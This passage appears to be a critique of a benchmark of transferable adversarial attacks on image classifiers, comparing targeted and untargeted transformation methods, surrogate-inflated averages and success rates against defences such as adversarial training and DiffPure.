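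Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally do better than those designed for untargeted ones. The Everywhere Attack, which aims at many regions of the image at once, averages 41.3% with the surrogate included and is the best of the four designed for targeted attacks. But L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, beats the Everywhere Attack by 15 points, and DeCoWA and BSR both do slightly better than the other three targeted designs.

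Including surrogates in the average can be even more misleading in targeted tests than in untargeted ones. A plain ensemble of four networks uses 1,200 gradients per image and has a published average success rate of 26.2%, compared with 14.8% for the logit attack. Nearly all of the ensemble's average comes from success on its own four surrogates. On the nine other victims, it reaches the chosen class on only 0.3% of images, while the logit attack does so on 8.4% with a quarter of the gradients.

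Strong defences stop nearly all of these attacks. Against the adversarially trained network, no targeted attack in the benchmark except OPS succeeds on more than 0.3% of images, however much compute it uses. OPS succeeds on 45.2%, and on 36% to 49% against randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure. On undefended convolutional networks, however, OPS succeeds on about 24%, compared with 55% for CFM.
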